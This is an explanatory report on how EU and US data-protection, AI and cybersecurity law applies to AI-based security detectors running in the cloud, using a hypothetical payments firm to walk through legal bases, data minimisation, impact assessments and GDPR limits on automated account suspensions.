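# Regulatory compliance of AI-based cybersecurity tools in the cloud

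## What do AI security tools in the cloud do, and which rules apply to them?

AI-based cybersecurity tools, or detectors, analyze the records that computer systems keep of their own activity and flag what looks like an attack. These records, called telemetry, cover such things as logins, network connections, running programs and file access. Many detectors can also suspend a user's account or cut a machine off from the network, sometimes before anyone has checked the alert. These actions are called automated responses.

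Several bodies of law apply to such a tool. Much telemetry describes what identifiable people did and when, so data protection law governs it. The software learns from data, which can bring it under the newer laws on AI. It protects systems that cybersecurity law and sector rules require companies to protect, and it often runs on someone else's computers. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a single statute covering all of this, so a company that buys a detector has to work out its duties under each law separately.

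Many companies are in that position. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 53% of EU businesses, and 85% of large ones, bought cloud services in 2025. Of the buyers, 65.5% used security software through the cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security monitoring and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, separately surveyed 536 practitioners about AI and found that 27% call their deployment mature, while 63% report significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. SANS sells training to the people it surveys and security vendors sponsor the AI survey, so the exact figures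 deserve some caution. The 79% also includes analysts who use AI on their own initiative, so it is a poor measure of how many tools can block anyone.

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage or finished software over the internet. A customer can rent bare virtual machines (infrastructure as a service), an environment in which to run its own programs (platform as a service) or a complete application such as web-based email (software as a service). Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud provider and the customer divide security duties. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer decides who gets an account and what data go in. Other duties depend on the service. A customer that rents a bare machine must patch its operating system, but a customer that buys web-based email leaves that to the seller. *AI-Driven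 Security in Cloud Computing* (Shaffi, 2025) attributes widespread misconfiguration to poorly defined boundaries between these duties. The division also limits detection, because a customer can collect telemetry only from the layers that the provider opens to it.

A hypothetical payments firm in the EU with 3,000 staff buys a detector from a software vendor, which runs it in EU data centres owned by a US cloud company. Telemetry from the staff's laptops, email and internal payment systems flows there continuously. The detector works mainly by behaviour analytics, which means it learns what is normal for each user or device and flags departures from it. It can suspend a staff account without human approval. Late one evening, the account of an employee in the finance department logs in from a country where she has never worked and opens 400 files in an hour. Someone may have stolen her password,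 or she may be travelling and working to a deadline.

### From a login to a suspended account

Her login first has to reach the detector. Organisations commonly use SIEM (security information and event management) software to collect and correlate security records from many systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide for people who run such software, lists ways this stage goes wrong. One system labels the address a connection came from "src_ip", another "sourceAddress", and clocks run in different time zones, so the software has to convert the records to a common format before it can compare them. If a company has twelve servers that check staff logins but only ten send their logs, the SIEM also misses whatever happens on the other two.

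The detector then turns the raw records into features, which are numbers a model can use, such as the distance from the employee's usual location or the number of files she opened in the past hour. It computes a score from these features. A very simple score is the number of standard deviations between tonight's value and her average, z = (x − μ)/σ. If she normally opens 30 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, 400 files give z = 37. Commercial products combine many such measures, often with weights that the vendor does not disclose.

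The tool raises an alert when the combined score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. If the threshold is too high, the tool misses attacks, and if it is too low, the team gets too many false positives, which are alerts or blocks triggered by harmless activity. The Australian Signals Directorate considers too many false positives the more common problem, because security teams prefer to collect too much data.

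The alert goes to the security operations centre, the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. A first-line analyst either closes it or passes it to a more senior colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Closing an alert can therefore be as final as a block, though hardly anyone outside the team will notice it.

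An automated response can follow this review or skip it. The software follows a playbook, a list of steps written in advance for a given type of event: isolate the machine, block the traffic, revoke the credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate it. It also says that a company automating its responses may need legal counsel or compliance experts as well as engineers. At the payments firm, the suspension takes seconds, and a person reviews it afterwards.

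### Types of detector and how predictable they are

The oldest method is the signature rule, which raises an alert when a file, an address or a sequence of events matches a known bad pattern. The tool reads only the fields specified in the rule, anyone with access can inspect the rule, and the same record always produces the same result. However, this method misses attacks that nobody has described yet.

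A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, then sorts new files, messages or connections into those two categories. It normally gives the same input the same score until the vendor retrains it. But its scores come from a large set of learned weights, not from rules a person can read, and it may miss an attack unlike anything in its training examples.

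Behaviour analytics uses far more data about each person, because it needs a history of their habits to identify unusual behaviour. Even if the calculation is perfectly repeatable, its result will change as the person's baseline changes. If the finance employee makes the same trip every month, the same 400 files may raise no alert by the summer. The alerts can also lack detail. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) note in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that a machine-learning alert may report only that traffic to a machine has increased, while a signature alert may name the exact vulnerability under attack. The alert they invented for their experiment read only "Suspicious behaviour".

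The newest AI security tools are language-model agents. An agent takes an alert, chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides whether to search again or give a verdict. Some can also choose a response. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from older systems because an agent decides what further evidence to gather, whereas older systems process evidence by a fixed procedure. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, classes generative AI as nondeterministic, meaning that identical inputs may produce different outputs.

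Eilertsen and colleagues measured how much language models' verdicts vary by giving four models the same alert and the same half hour of server logs, 100 times each. The models could pick from prepared database queries, write one of their own and search text logs for keywords. When the logs contained a real attack, GPT-5-mini returned "malicious" every time, while Gemma 3 returned "malicious" in 81 runs, "uncertain" in 15 and "benign" in 4. On logs from a quiet period, Gemma 3 returned "benign" in 52 runs and "uncertain" in 48, while GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" in all 100. These models are small or old, and current ones may well be more consistent, but a firm that reruns an investigation still cannot count on getting the same answer.

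Agents can also be consistently wrong. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded telemetry and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common designs they used. They were much more likely to close an attack alert when their own searches had found nothing. Having an agent review its own verdict made the results worse, with one such method correcting 16 errors but introducing 79. A redesigned system, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another judges the dispute, missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, although the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts.

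The test was also easier than it sounds, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody could have known to do that without hindsight, but the five ordinary agents still did badly on a sample where a crude fixed rule could have done well. One recorded scenario is also weak evidence of how any of these systems would perform elsewhere.

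Products mix these methods. The payments firm's detector relies mainly on behaviour analytics, with some signature rules. Its vendor has begun to offer an agent that investigates alerts before the account is suspended.

### The legal roles

Under the European laws, a party's duties depend on its role. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it professionally. A cloud provider does not count as a provider under the AI Act merely because it hosts someone else's system.

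On the simplest reading, the payments firm is the controller and deployer, the vendor is the processor and provider, and the cloud company is a further processor that works for the vendor. If the vendor also uses the firm's telemetry to improve the detector for other customers, it has a purpose of its own and probably becomes a controller for that use, whatever its role is called in the contract. If the firm built its own detector and put it into service under its own name, the firm would be the provider.

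### The rules, by question

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| May the firm use the data? | GDPR; national laws on monitoring staff | Federal wiretapping law and state privacy laws; no general federal privacy statute |
| May the tool act? | GDPR limits on solely automated decisions; national employment law | Mainly contract and employment law; California's rules on automated decisions |
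| Does the law regulate the AI system itself? | AI Act | No general federal statute; some state laws |
| Is security adequate? | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance; NIS2 Directive for other important sectors; Cyber Resilience Act for makers of digital products; GDPR | Sector rules, notably for finance and health care; consumer-protection law |
| Can the firm prove it? | Record-keeping and reporting duties within the laws above | Breach-notification laws; regulators' examinations; audits that customers demand by contract |

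The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. It has no equivalent of the AI Act.

The GDPR applies to the payments firm as soon as the first record leaves a laptop. The firm needs a legal basis for the monitoring, most plausibly its legitimate interest, which allows necessary processing unless the rights of the people affected outweigh that interest. It may also need an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to those people. The suspension may fall under the limits on automated decisions, depending on how seriously being locked out affects the employee. The requirements under the AI Act depend largely on whether the detector is a high-risk AI system, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. DORA applies because the firm is in the payments business, and it keeps the firm responsible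 for security even where the vendor and the cloud company do the work. To demonstrate compliance to a regulator, the firm will need an audit trail, a stored record from which a reviewer can reconstruct the tool's inputs, decisions and actions.

Monitoring everything staff do may help a firm satisfy a security supervisor but get it into trouble with a data protection authority.

### Changing software and decisions without an author

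Most of these rules assume that the software now running is the software that was assessed, and that a person is responsible for each decision. Detectors do not fit either assumption well. The payments firm's baselines change with its staff's habits, the vendor can update the model without the firm doing anything, and an agent may analyze the same evidence differently on each run. As a result, an assessment from January no longer fully describes the tool running in June.

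It is just as hard to say who suspended the finance employee's account, because several people contributed but none of them decided that she should lose access that evening. The vendor's engineers chose the model and a default threshold. Someone at the firm switched on the playbook months earlier, with no particular employee in mind. The analyst on duty saw the alert after the account was locked.

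The severity of the problem depends on the rule. The GDPR's security rules, like much of EU cybersecurity law, require measures "appropriate" to the risk, and a tool that changes weekly can meet that standard, arguably better than one that never changes. Problems are more likely where a rule requires a fixed version to test, a reason for a decision or an identifiable human decision. Experts GAO consulted complained of outdated frameworks and fragmented regulation, and GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Its policy options include human authorisation for consequential actions. Security teams are nevertheless taking on oversight. In the SANS Institute survey, 76% had a role in governing their organisation's AI, and more than half said that no formal audit framework existed to support it.

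## When may personal data be used to detect attacks?

EU law generally lets a company analyze personal data to detect attacks without asking for consent. The company must have a legal basis, use only the data it needs, and must not reuse that data for incompatible purposes. Deciding how much data it needs is the hard part, because behaviour analytics usually works better with more data.

### Why telemetry is usually personal data

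The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of the payments firm's telemetry clearly meets that definition, since a login record contains a user name and the firm knows who has which laptop. It is less clear whether records without names do, such as a log showing only that an unknown internet address tried 200 passwords.

The leading ruling on security logs is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Breyer sued the German state because most of its public websites logged every visit, in order to prevent attacks and prosecute attackers. The logs included the page requested, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider could match it to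 him.

The court held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law did not let the provider give the name directly to the operator, but after an attack the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. The address would not have been personal data if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Because security teams can have attackers traced in this way, the addresses of harmless visitors are personal data too.

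The court was applying the GDPR's 1995 predecessor, but the definition of personal data is essentially the same today. Some telemetry is not personal data, such as the processor load on a server that hundreds of people share. The same measurement from one employee's laptop could be personal data because it may show when she was working.

### Coded telemetry in the vendor's hands

Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. The payments firm could send records about "user 7f3a" to its vendor and keep the key, which links that code to the finance employee. The records remain personal data for the firm because it has the key, but it is less certain whether they are personal data for the vendor.

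The CJEU addressed a similar situation in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, argued that coded data are always personal data as long as a key exists somewhere.

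The judges disagreed, holding that coded data might not be personal for a recipient that cannot undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as comparing the records with other information. But they also held that the duty to inform people depends on what the original controller knows when it collects the data. The Board therefore had to disclose that Deloitte might receive the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

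A security vendor will often fail the second condition. Telemetry contains device names, file paths and email addresses, and a path such as "/home/maria.lopez/" reveals the user name even when the user name field next to it is coded. A record without such details may still identify someone by her routine. However good the coding is, the firm also has to list the vendor, or at least its category, among the recipients in its privacy notice.

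Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, warns against a narrow definition of personal data that ignores the harm of singling people out, especially in profiling or when someone acts on the result. Behaviour analytics involves both, since it can distinguish one user from 2,999 colleagues and suspend her account without learning her name. The court also left open whether a processor can ever treat coded data as anonymous. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the UK's data protection regulator says it cannot, because a processor acts for the controller that holds the key. A firm would be unwise to rely on coding data to avoid the GDPR, though coding is still a useful safeguard.

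### Choosing a legal basis

The GDPR has six legal bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interest. A private company running a detector can realistically rely on legitimate interest or legal obligation.

Recital 49 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest for processing personal data, but only when the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code.

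The recital lists public authorities, emergency response teams, telecoms providers and security vendors, but not ordinary companies that protect their own systems. This probably makes little difference, because the binding rule in Article 6(1)(f) contains no such list. In Breyer's case, the CJEU accepted that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its sites running. German law, on a strict reading, let operators use visitors' data without consent only to provide the service and charge for it. The court rejected that reading because it left no room to weigh the operator's interest against the visitor's, but it did not decide that logging every visit was lawful.

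A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a test with three steps:

1. The company or a third party has a real and lawful interest, such as keeping intruders out of a payment system.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, so no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same result.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh the company's interest.

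The consultation draft of the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interest advises companies not to treat this legal basis as either a last resort or an automatic choice. The Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. According to the National Law Review, the draft also cautions that some security measures involve extensive and potentially intrusive analysis of messages and metadata, which affects the balance in step three. The Board adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

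Legal obligation looks like the easier basis for the firm, because people have no right to object to processing that a legal obligation requires. If the firm relies on legitimate interest, they can object, and the firm must then show compelling grounds to continue. Recital 121 of the NIS2 Directive, also on EUR-Lex, states that security processing by the organisations NIS2 covers "could be considered" lawful on the basis of legal obligation. It also allows for legitimate interest, including for security vendors acting on those organisations' behalf. It mentions IP addresses, web addresses, domain names, email addresses and some time stamps as data that security work could require.

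The word "could" leaves the choice open, and a recital cannot create a legal basis by itself. NIS2's binding text requires organisations to process only the personal data necessary for the directive's purposes and to follow the GDPR. NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national laws, and the exact obligation depends on the country.

In its non-binding *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts legal obligation as a basis for web-filtering gateways only where a law explicitly imposes that obligation. In its view, the GDPR's security duty does not by itself oblige anyone to install such a gateway, but legitimate interest can serve as the basis instead.

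The same reasoning is persuasive for detectors. DORA explicitly requires the payments firm to have mechanisms for detecting anomalous activity, so the firm has a good argument that it is legally obliged to monitor logins to its payment systems. DORA does not require it to build a behavioural profile of every employee, so legitimate interest is the safer basis for doing that, and the firm should do the balancing exercise even if it also cites DORA.

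Consent is a poor legal basis for using personal data to detect attacks. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, and the recitals rule it out where there is a clear imbalance between the parties or where people cannot refuse without detriment. An employee who wants to keep her job is in a weak position to refuse her employer's security software. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so an insider planning to steal data could opt out of monitoring. A contract is no better as a basis, since a firm can employ and pay someone without profiling her logins.

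### The test applied to the finance employee

The payments firm has a strong interest under step one. An intruder with a finance account could redirect payments or copy customers' bank details, and those customers also have an interest in the firm's security.

Necessity is harder to show. The firm could reduce the risk of stolen passwords by issuing physical security keys, which collect almost no data about behaviour. But a key does not stop an attacker who takes over a session after login, or an employee who misuses her own account, so the firm can reasonably argue that it needs some monitoring after login. It can justify recording the country of the login and the number of files opened, because the alert depends on both, but it would struggle to justify recording the employee's screen, which the alert does not need.

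In step three, the firm has to consider what its staff reasonably expect. The finance employee probably expects her employer to log access to payment files, especially if the firm has told her it does. She may not expect its record of login locations to show where she spends her evenings, as it would if she often works while travelling. The scale also counts against the firm, because it continuously monitors 3,000 people, almost none of whom are attackers.

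The monitoring also covers outsiders, such as customers and job applicants who email the firm. They have less reason than staff to expect a detector to profile them. The firm may need to scan their attachments for malicious code, but it would have trouble explaining why it needs a baseline of their writing habits.

On these facts, the firm would probably pass the test for login and file-access records on work systems, provided it limits who can see them and tells people about the monitoring. Its case is weaker for message content and private browsing. Passing the test would allow the firm to use the data to detect attacks, but not necessarily to suspend her account based on it.

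### Detection, training and reuse

The firm may want to detect attacks by comparing a new login with the employee's baseline. It may also want to train its own model on past records from the same telemetry, or give those records to another department. A justification for detection does not automatically cover training or sharing.

Behaviour analytics depends on a baseline, so keeping that baseline up to date is part of detection. Training a separate classifier on a year of stored telemetry goes further, because the firm may have to keep records it would otherwise have deleted, and analysts must label past events as attacks or harmless activity.

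The firm has a good case for training its own model because the security purpose is still the same or closely related. Under recital 50 of the GDPR, a company needs no separate legal basis for a further use that is compatible with the original purpose. It must still show that the training requires these data. The finance employee's name, for example, does not help a classifier detect malicious software. If the vendor uses the data to train models for its other customers, that also raises questions about who the controller is.

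Reuse outside security is much harder to justify. Suppose the personnel department asks for login times to check who arrives late. Recital 50 of the GDPR lists the factors to consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the context and people's reasonable expectations, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards. Here the link is weak, because lateness is not a security problem. Staff were told that the logs protect the company's systems, the logs show their daily routines, and they could be warned or dismissed as a result. This reuse would therefore probably be incompatible with the original purpose. CNIL likewise rules out incompatible reuse of web-filtering data and warns that filtering must not become excessive surveillance of staff.

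If the 400 files turn out to be customer records that the employee was copying for a competitor, investigating her is still security work. The firm may also report a suspected crime and give the authorities the records of the incident, but not a copy of everyone's logs. Recital 50 treats passing on the relevant data as a legitimate interest, unless a binding duty of secrecy prevents it.

### How much data behaviour analytics needs

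The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Security teams can fairly cite the word "adequate" to argue for collecting enough data, because a detector with too little history produces more false positives. Each of these can lead an analyst to look through an innocent person's records, so collecting less data can mean more intrusion for some people.

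But more data do not always help. Suppose the detector estimates the finance employee's average number of files per hour from n hours of records. If the hours are independent, the standard error of that average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of her hourly count. With a σ of 10 files, 100 hours of records give a standard error of 1 file, and 1,600 hours reduce it to 0.25. Both errors are tiny compared with tonight's 400 files, so the extra records do not help the detector recognize that number as unusual.

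A longer history may still be useful for rare but regular events. For example, finance staff may open far more files when they close the annual accounts, and a detector with three months of records would flag them every year. But the company could keep last year's monthly averages and delete the detailed records behind them, or compare each employee with colleagues who do the same job. Under recital 39, a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, so it has to consider these options.

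Pseudonymisation and field filtering, which means removing or shortening parts of a record, affect detection in different ways:

| Measure | What the detector can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each name with a permanent code | Compare each person with her own baseline | Clues in the name itself, such as an account that imitates an administrator's |
| Change the codes every day | Compare events within one day | Any baseline longer than a day |
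| Keep a website's domain but not the full address | Recognise a known malicious domain | Spot one malicious page on a reputable site |
| Keep the country of a login but not the city | Flag an unfamiliar country | Notice logins from two distant cities in one country |
| Count opened files without recording their names | See the jump from 30 files to 400 | Tell payroll records from canteen menus |

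Replacing a user's name with a permanent code has very little effect on detection, because the tool only has to link records that belong to the same person. The firm can look up the name once an alert justifies it. For tools delivered as software as a service, CNIL recommends replacing or disguising user identifiers before the data are sent to the cloud, and limiting the vendor's ability to identify users as far as possible. A gateway that relies on its vendor to categorise websites should send only the domain, not the full address.

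CNIL does not estimate how many attacks such limits would let through. A firm can measure the effect by replaying past telemetry with one field removed and counting the extra missed attacks and false positives. If the results do not change, the firm has no good reason to collect the field. Most firms have few confirmed intrusions to replay, so they would have to add simulated attacks, and the reliability of the result would depend on how realistic those attacks are. The test would still be better evidence of necessity than a vendor's assurance that more data improve accuracy.

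### Messages and encrypted traffic

Reading messages intrudes more on privacy than counting logins, and other rules apply to it alongside the GDPR. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires EU countries to prohibit the interception of communications over public networks without the users' consent, except where the law authorises it. NIS2 leaves these rules in place, so a company cannot treat its cybersecurity duties as permission to read messages.

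The directive mainly concerns public networks and services, so a company's internal chat system may fall outside it, but emails to and from customers cross public networks. National laws differ on how far an employer may inspect messages on its own systems. The directive also generally requires consent for reading information stored on a user's device, with narrow exceptions, though it is less clear how that rule applies to security software on employer-owned laptops. The payments firm needs advice on the law of each country where it has staff.

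The issue is most acute with encrypted web traffic. Most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody between the browser and the site can read it. Attackers use it too, so malicious files often arrive encrypted. To detect them, a company can route traffic through a gateway that decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The gateway briefly holds all of this traffic in readable form, which may include passwords and medical results.

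CNIL permits this kind of decryption but surrounds it with conditions:

- Employers should keep a list of sites that the gateway does not decrypt because they pose no particular risk, such as those of banks, health services and public administrations. Staff can have a procedure for proposing additions.
- The gateway should not store the decrypted content unless it finds something malicious. It may then keep the original request to help identify the threat.
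- The log can normally include the user's identity, the device's IP address, all or part of the web address, the time, the category of site and the action taken. Full addresses need extra protection because they can contain personal data.
- Employers should tell staff which categories of site they exclude from decryption, and that traffic also passes through the gateway when people work from home.

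The guidance covers only web-filtering gateways for professional use. In its summary of the public consultation, CNIL (2026) confirmed that the guidance excludes software that detects attacks on individual devices, tools that look for data leaving the company, and web application firewalls. The payments firm's detector reads telemetry from laptops, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy. But the principle of inspecting content only where there is a reason to, and discarding what turns out to be harmless, still fits the detector well.

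The list of excluded sites also helps a firm avoid collecting special categories of data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from processing unless a specific exception applies. For example, traffic to a clinic or a trade union can reveal a person's health or union membership. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so balancing the firm's interests against the person's cannot justify the processing. Recital 121 of NIS2 allows national law to let authorities and official incident response teams process such data for security, but it has no equivalent for ordinary companies. A firm that decrypts all traffic will almost certainly collect some of these data and may have no clear exception to rely on.

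The firm should first try to detect attacks without decrypting traffic. The destination, timing and volume of a connection can reveal that a laptop is sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at night, even if the contents are unreadable. This approach will miss a malicious file hidden in an ordinary download, which is the best argument for decrypting selected traffic.

### When the firm needs an impact assessment

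The GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that is used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. A detector that suspends accounts may meet that description, depending on how serious a suspension is.

The firm does not have to settle that point first. For web-filtering gateways, CNIL calls for an assessment if at least two of four criteria apply: sensitive or highly personal data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them, so a detector that continuously monitors 3,000 staff meets at least three of the criteria. Even where an assessment is optional, CNIL considers it good practice because it records the reasons for each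 choice and lets the data protection officer, the firm's internal adviser on these rules, comment before deployment. CNIL also recommends involving staff representatives. National lists of processing that requires an assessment still vary, but the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would replace them with a single EU list and template.

Under the GDPR, a data protection impact assessment must contain at least a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of its necessity, proportionality and risks to people, and the measures that address those risks. For a detector, the description should list every field the tool collects, where it goes and who can read it. It should also cover detection and training separately and state which automated responses are switched on. The necessity section should explain why each field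 is needed, ideally with results from replayed telemetry, and why less intrusive measures would not be enough.

The risk section should cover the detector's mistakes. If the tool wrongly flags one employee in a thousand each day, a firm with 3,000 staff will get about three false alerts a day, or 750 over 250 working days. People who work nights, travel often or have irregular hours for medical reasons may be flagged more often than colleagues with fixed routines, because their activity is less regular. The firm should measure this difference and plan how wrongly flagged employees can quickly regain access.

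The stored telemetry is itself a risk because it shows who has access to what and when people are usually away, which an intruder could use to target the rest of the company. CNIL recommends restricting access to authorised administrators, requiring multifactor authentication from them and protecting the logs against alteration.

If a high risk remains after these measures, the firm must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing the data. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. A routine update to the list of malicious domains probably does not require a review, but switching on the vendor's new investigation agent does, because the agent can select which of an employee's records to search without human direction.

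## When may a detector monitor or block a person?

A detector can usually take small protective steps by itself, such as asking someone to log in again. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits it from making decisions that seriously affect a person unless a human is genuinely involved or an exception applies. Human rights and labour law give employees further protection. What a detector may do also depends on how often it is wrong, and a vendor's accuracy figure can make errors seem much rarer than they are.

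### Why most flagged logins are harmless

Suppose the payments firm's customers log in 1,000,000 times a day, and 10 of those logins are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious logins and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about 1% of flagged logins are therefore malicious (9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000)). The vendor could still truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the tool classifies almost all of the million logins correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.999%.

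With 100,000 harmless logins for every malicious one, even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. For half its alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless login in 100,000.

An alert still raises the chance that a login is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which justifies checking the login but not treating the customer as a criminal. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A record that reads "unusual login, score 92" is accurate even if the customer was logging in on holiday, whereas "account compromised" would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

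Whether these errors are proportionate depends on what the tool does next. If the firm asks everyone it flags to enter a code from their phone, which takes 30 seconds, the 1,000 harmless customers lose about eight hours in total. If it locks each of them out for two hours, they lose 2,000 hours, and some may miss a rent payment.

The firm can also require a second sign of an attack before it locks anyone out, such as a new payee added minutes after the login. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 8.9 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, so nearly half of the lockouts would stop a real attack, but the firm would miss about one more attack a day. The second check may do less well in practice, because a customer who has just moved abroad could easily trigger both it and the original alert.

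### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or similarly significantly affects them. The leading ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it would protect the finance employee even if she had not objected. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated and its effect is serious enough.

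The GDPR does not define "decision", but the court reads the word broadly, and recital 71 includes "a measure" that affects someone. Suspending an account is almost certainly a decision, while an alert that only appears on an analyst's screen usually is not.

The suspension also looks solely automated, because whoever switched on the playbook never considered the finance employee's case.

The third condition is the hardest to apply to security tools. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. Recital 71's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Both suggest a fairly high threshold, but they give little guidance on a measure that lasts 20 minutes.

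### When a score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

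The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its work preparation, and the lender could not explain the score because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

A firm therefore cannot safely avoid Article 22 by having an analyst click "suspend" on every alert above 90. However, the ruling relies on a factual finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If analysts often reject high-scoring alerts after investigating them, the score is only one piece of evidence.

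The ruling probably matters most for vendors that sell risk scores to many companies. The payments firm controls both the score and the suspension, so it is responsible for the whole process with or without the ruling. A vendor that rates phone numbers or devices for hundreds of banks and shops is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If those customers almost always turn away people with a bad rating, the vendor may be making prohibited decisions even though it never blocks anyone itself.

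### Four automated responses

Blocking an IP address will rarely fall under Article 22. If an administrator has listed the address as a known source of attacks, the firewall only applies a choice a person has already made. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, does not count applying such a fixed rule as a decision. If a model selects the address by analysing behaviour, the block looks more like a decision, but losing access to a website for an hour is usually a minor inconvenience. The firm should still be careful with addresses that many people share, such as mobile network addresses, because one block can shut out hundreds of customers.

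A forced password reset is also minor for most people, who get back in within minutes, but it effectively locks out a customer who has lost the phone that receives the reset code. The firm can reduce this risk by having staff verify customers and restore access.

A customer locked out of payments has a much stronger claim. The ICO says an automated freeze on a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision because it affects the person's finances. A two-minute hold on one unusual transfer is probably not significant, but a freeze from Friday evening to Monday morning could leave someone unable to buy food. The firm often cannot tell which customers will suffer most, and the draft advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the firm can reliably identify them.

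The fourth case is an employee suspended for suspected data theft, and the firm must distinguish locking her account from suspending her from work. Locking the finance employee's account late in the evening, with a review 15 minutes later, probably does not affect her significantly. Sending her home for two weeks while the firm investigates very likely does, particularly if she loses pay or her colleagues find out why. If the personnel department suspends her because of the detector's score, without examining the files or asking her about the trip, the firm has probably breached Article 22 unless an exception applies.

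### Exceptions for security

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. None of these conditions specifically covers security.

Recital 71 says that the law may authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud and "to ensure the security and reliability of a service". But a company cannot rely on the recital alone, because it still needs a law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. For the payments firm, one candidate is DORA, which allows automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. DORA is weak support for automatically suspending staff, though, because isolating a server is different from locking out a person, and DORA gives that person no means of contesting the decision.

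The contract exception suits customers better than employees. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment company's contract may allow it to block a card or other payment instrument for objectively justified security reasons. The company must normally tell the customer before the block or immediately afterwards, and must lift it once those reasons no longer apply. A fraudster can empty an account in minutes, so the company can credibly argue that keeping payments safe requires an automatic block. It would find it harder to argue that its contract with the finance employee requires one, especially if an analyst is on duty. Explicit consent is as unsuitable for blocking staff as it is for monitoring them.

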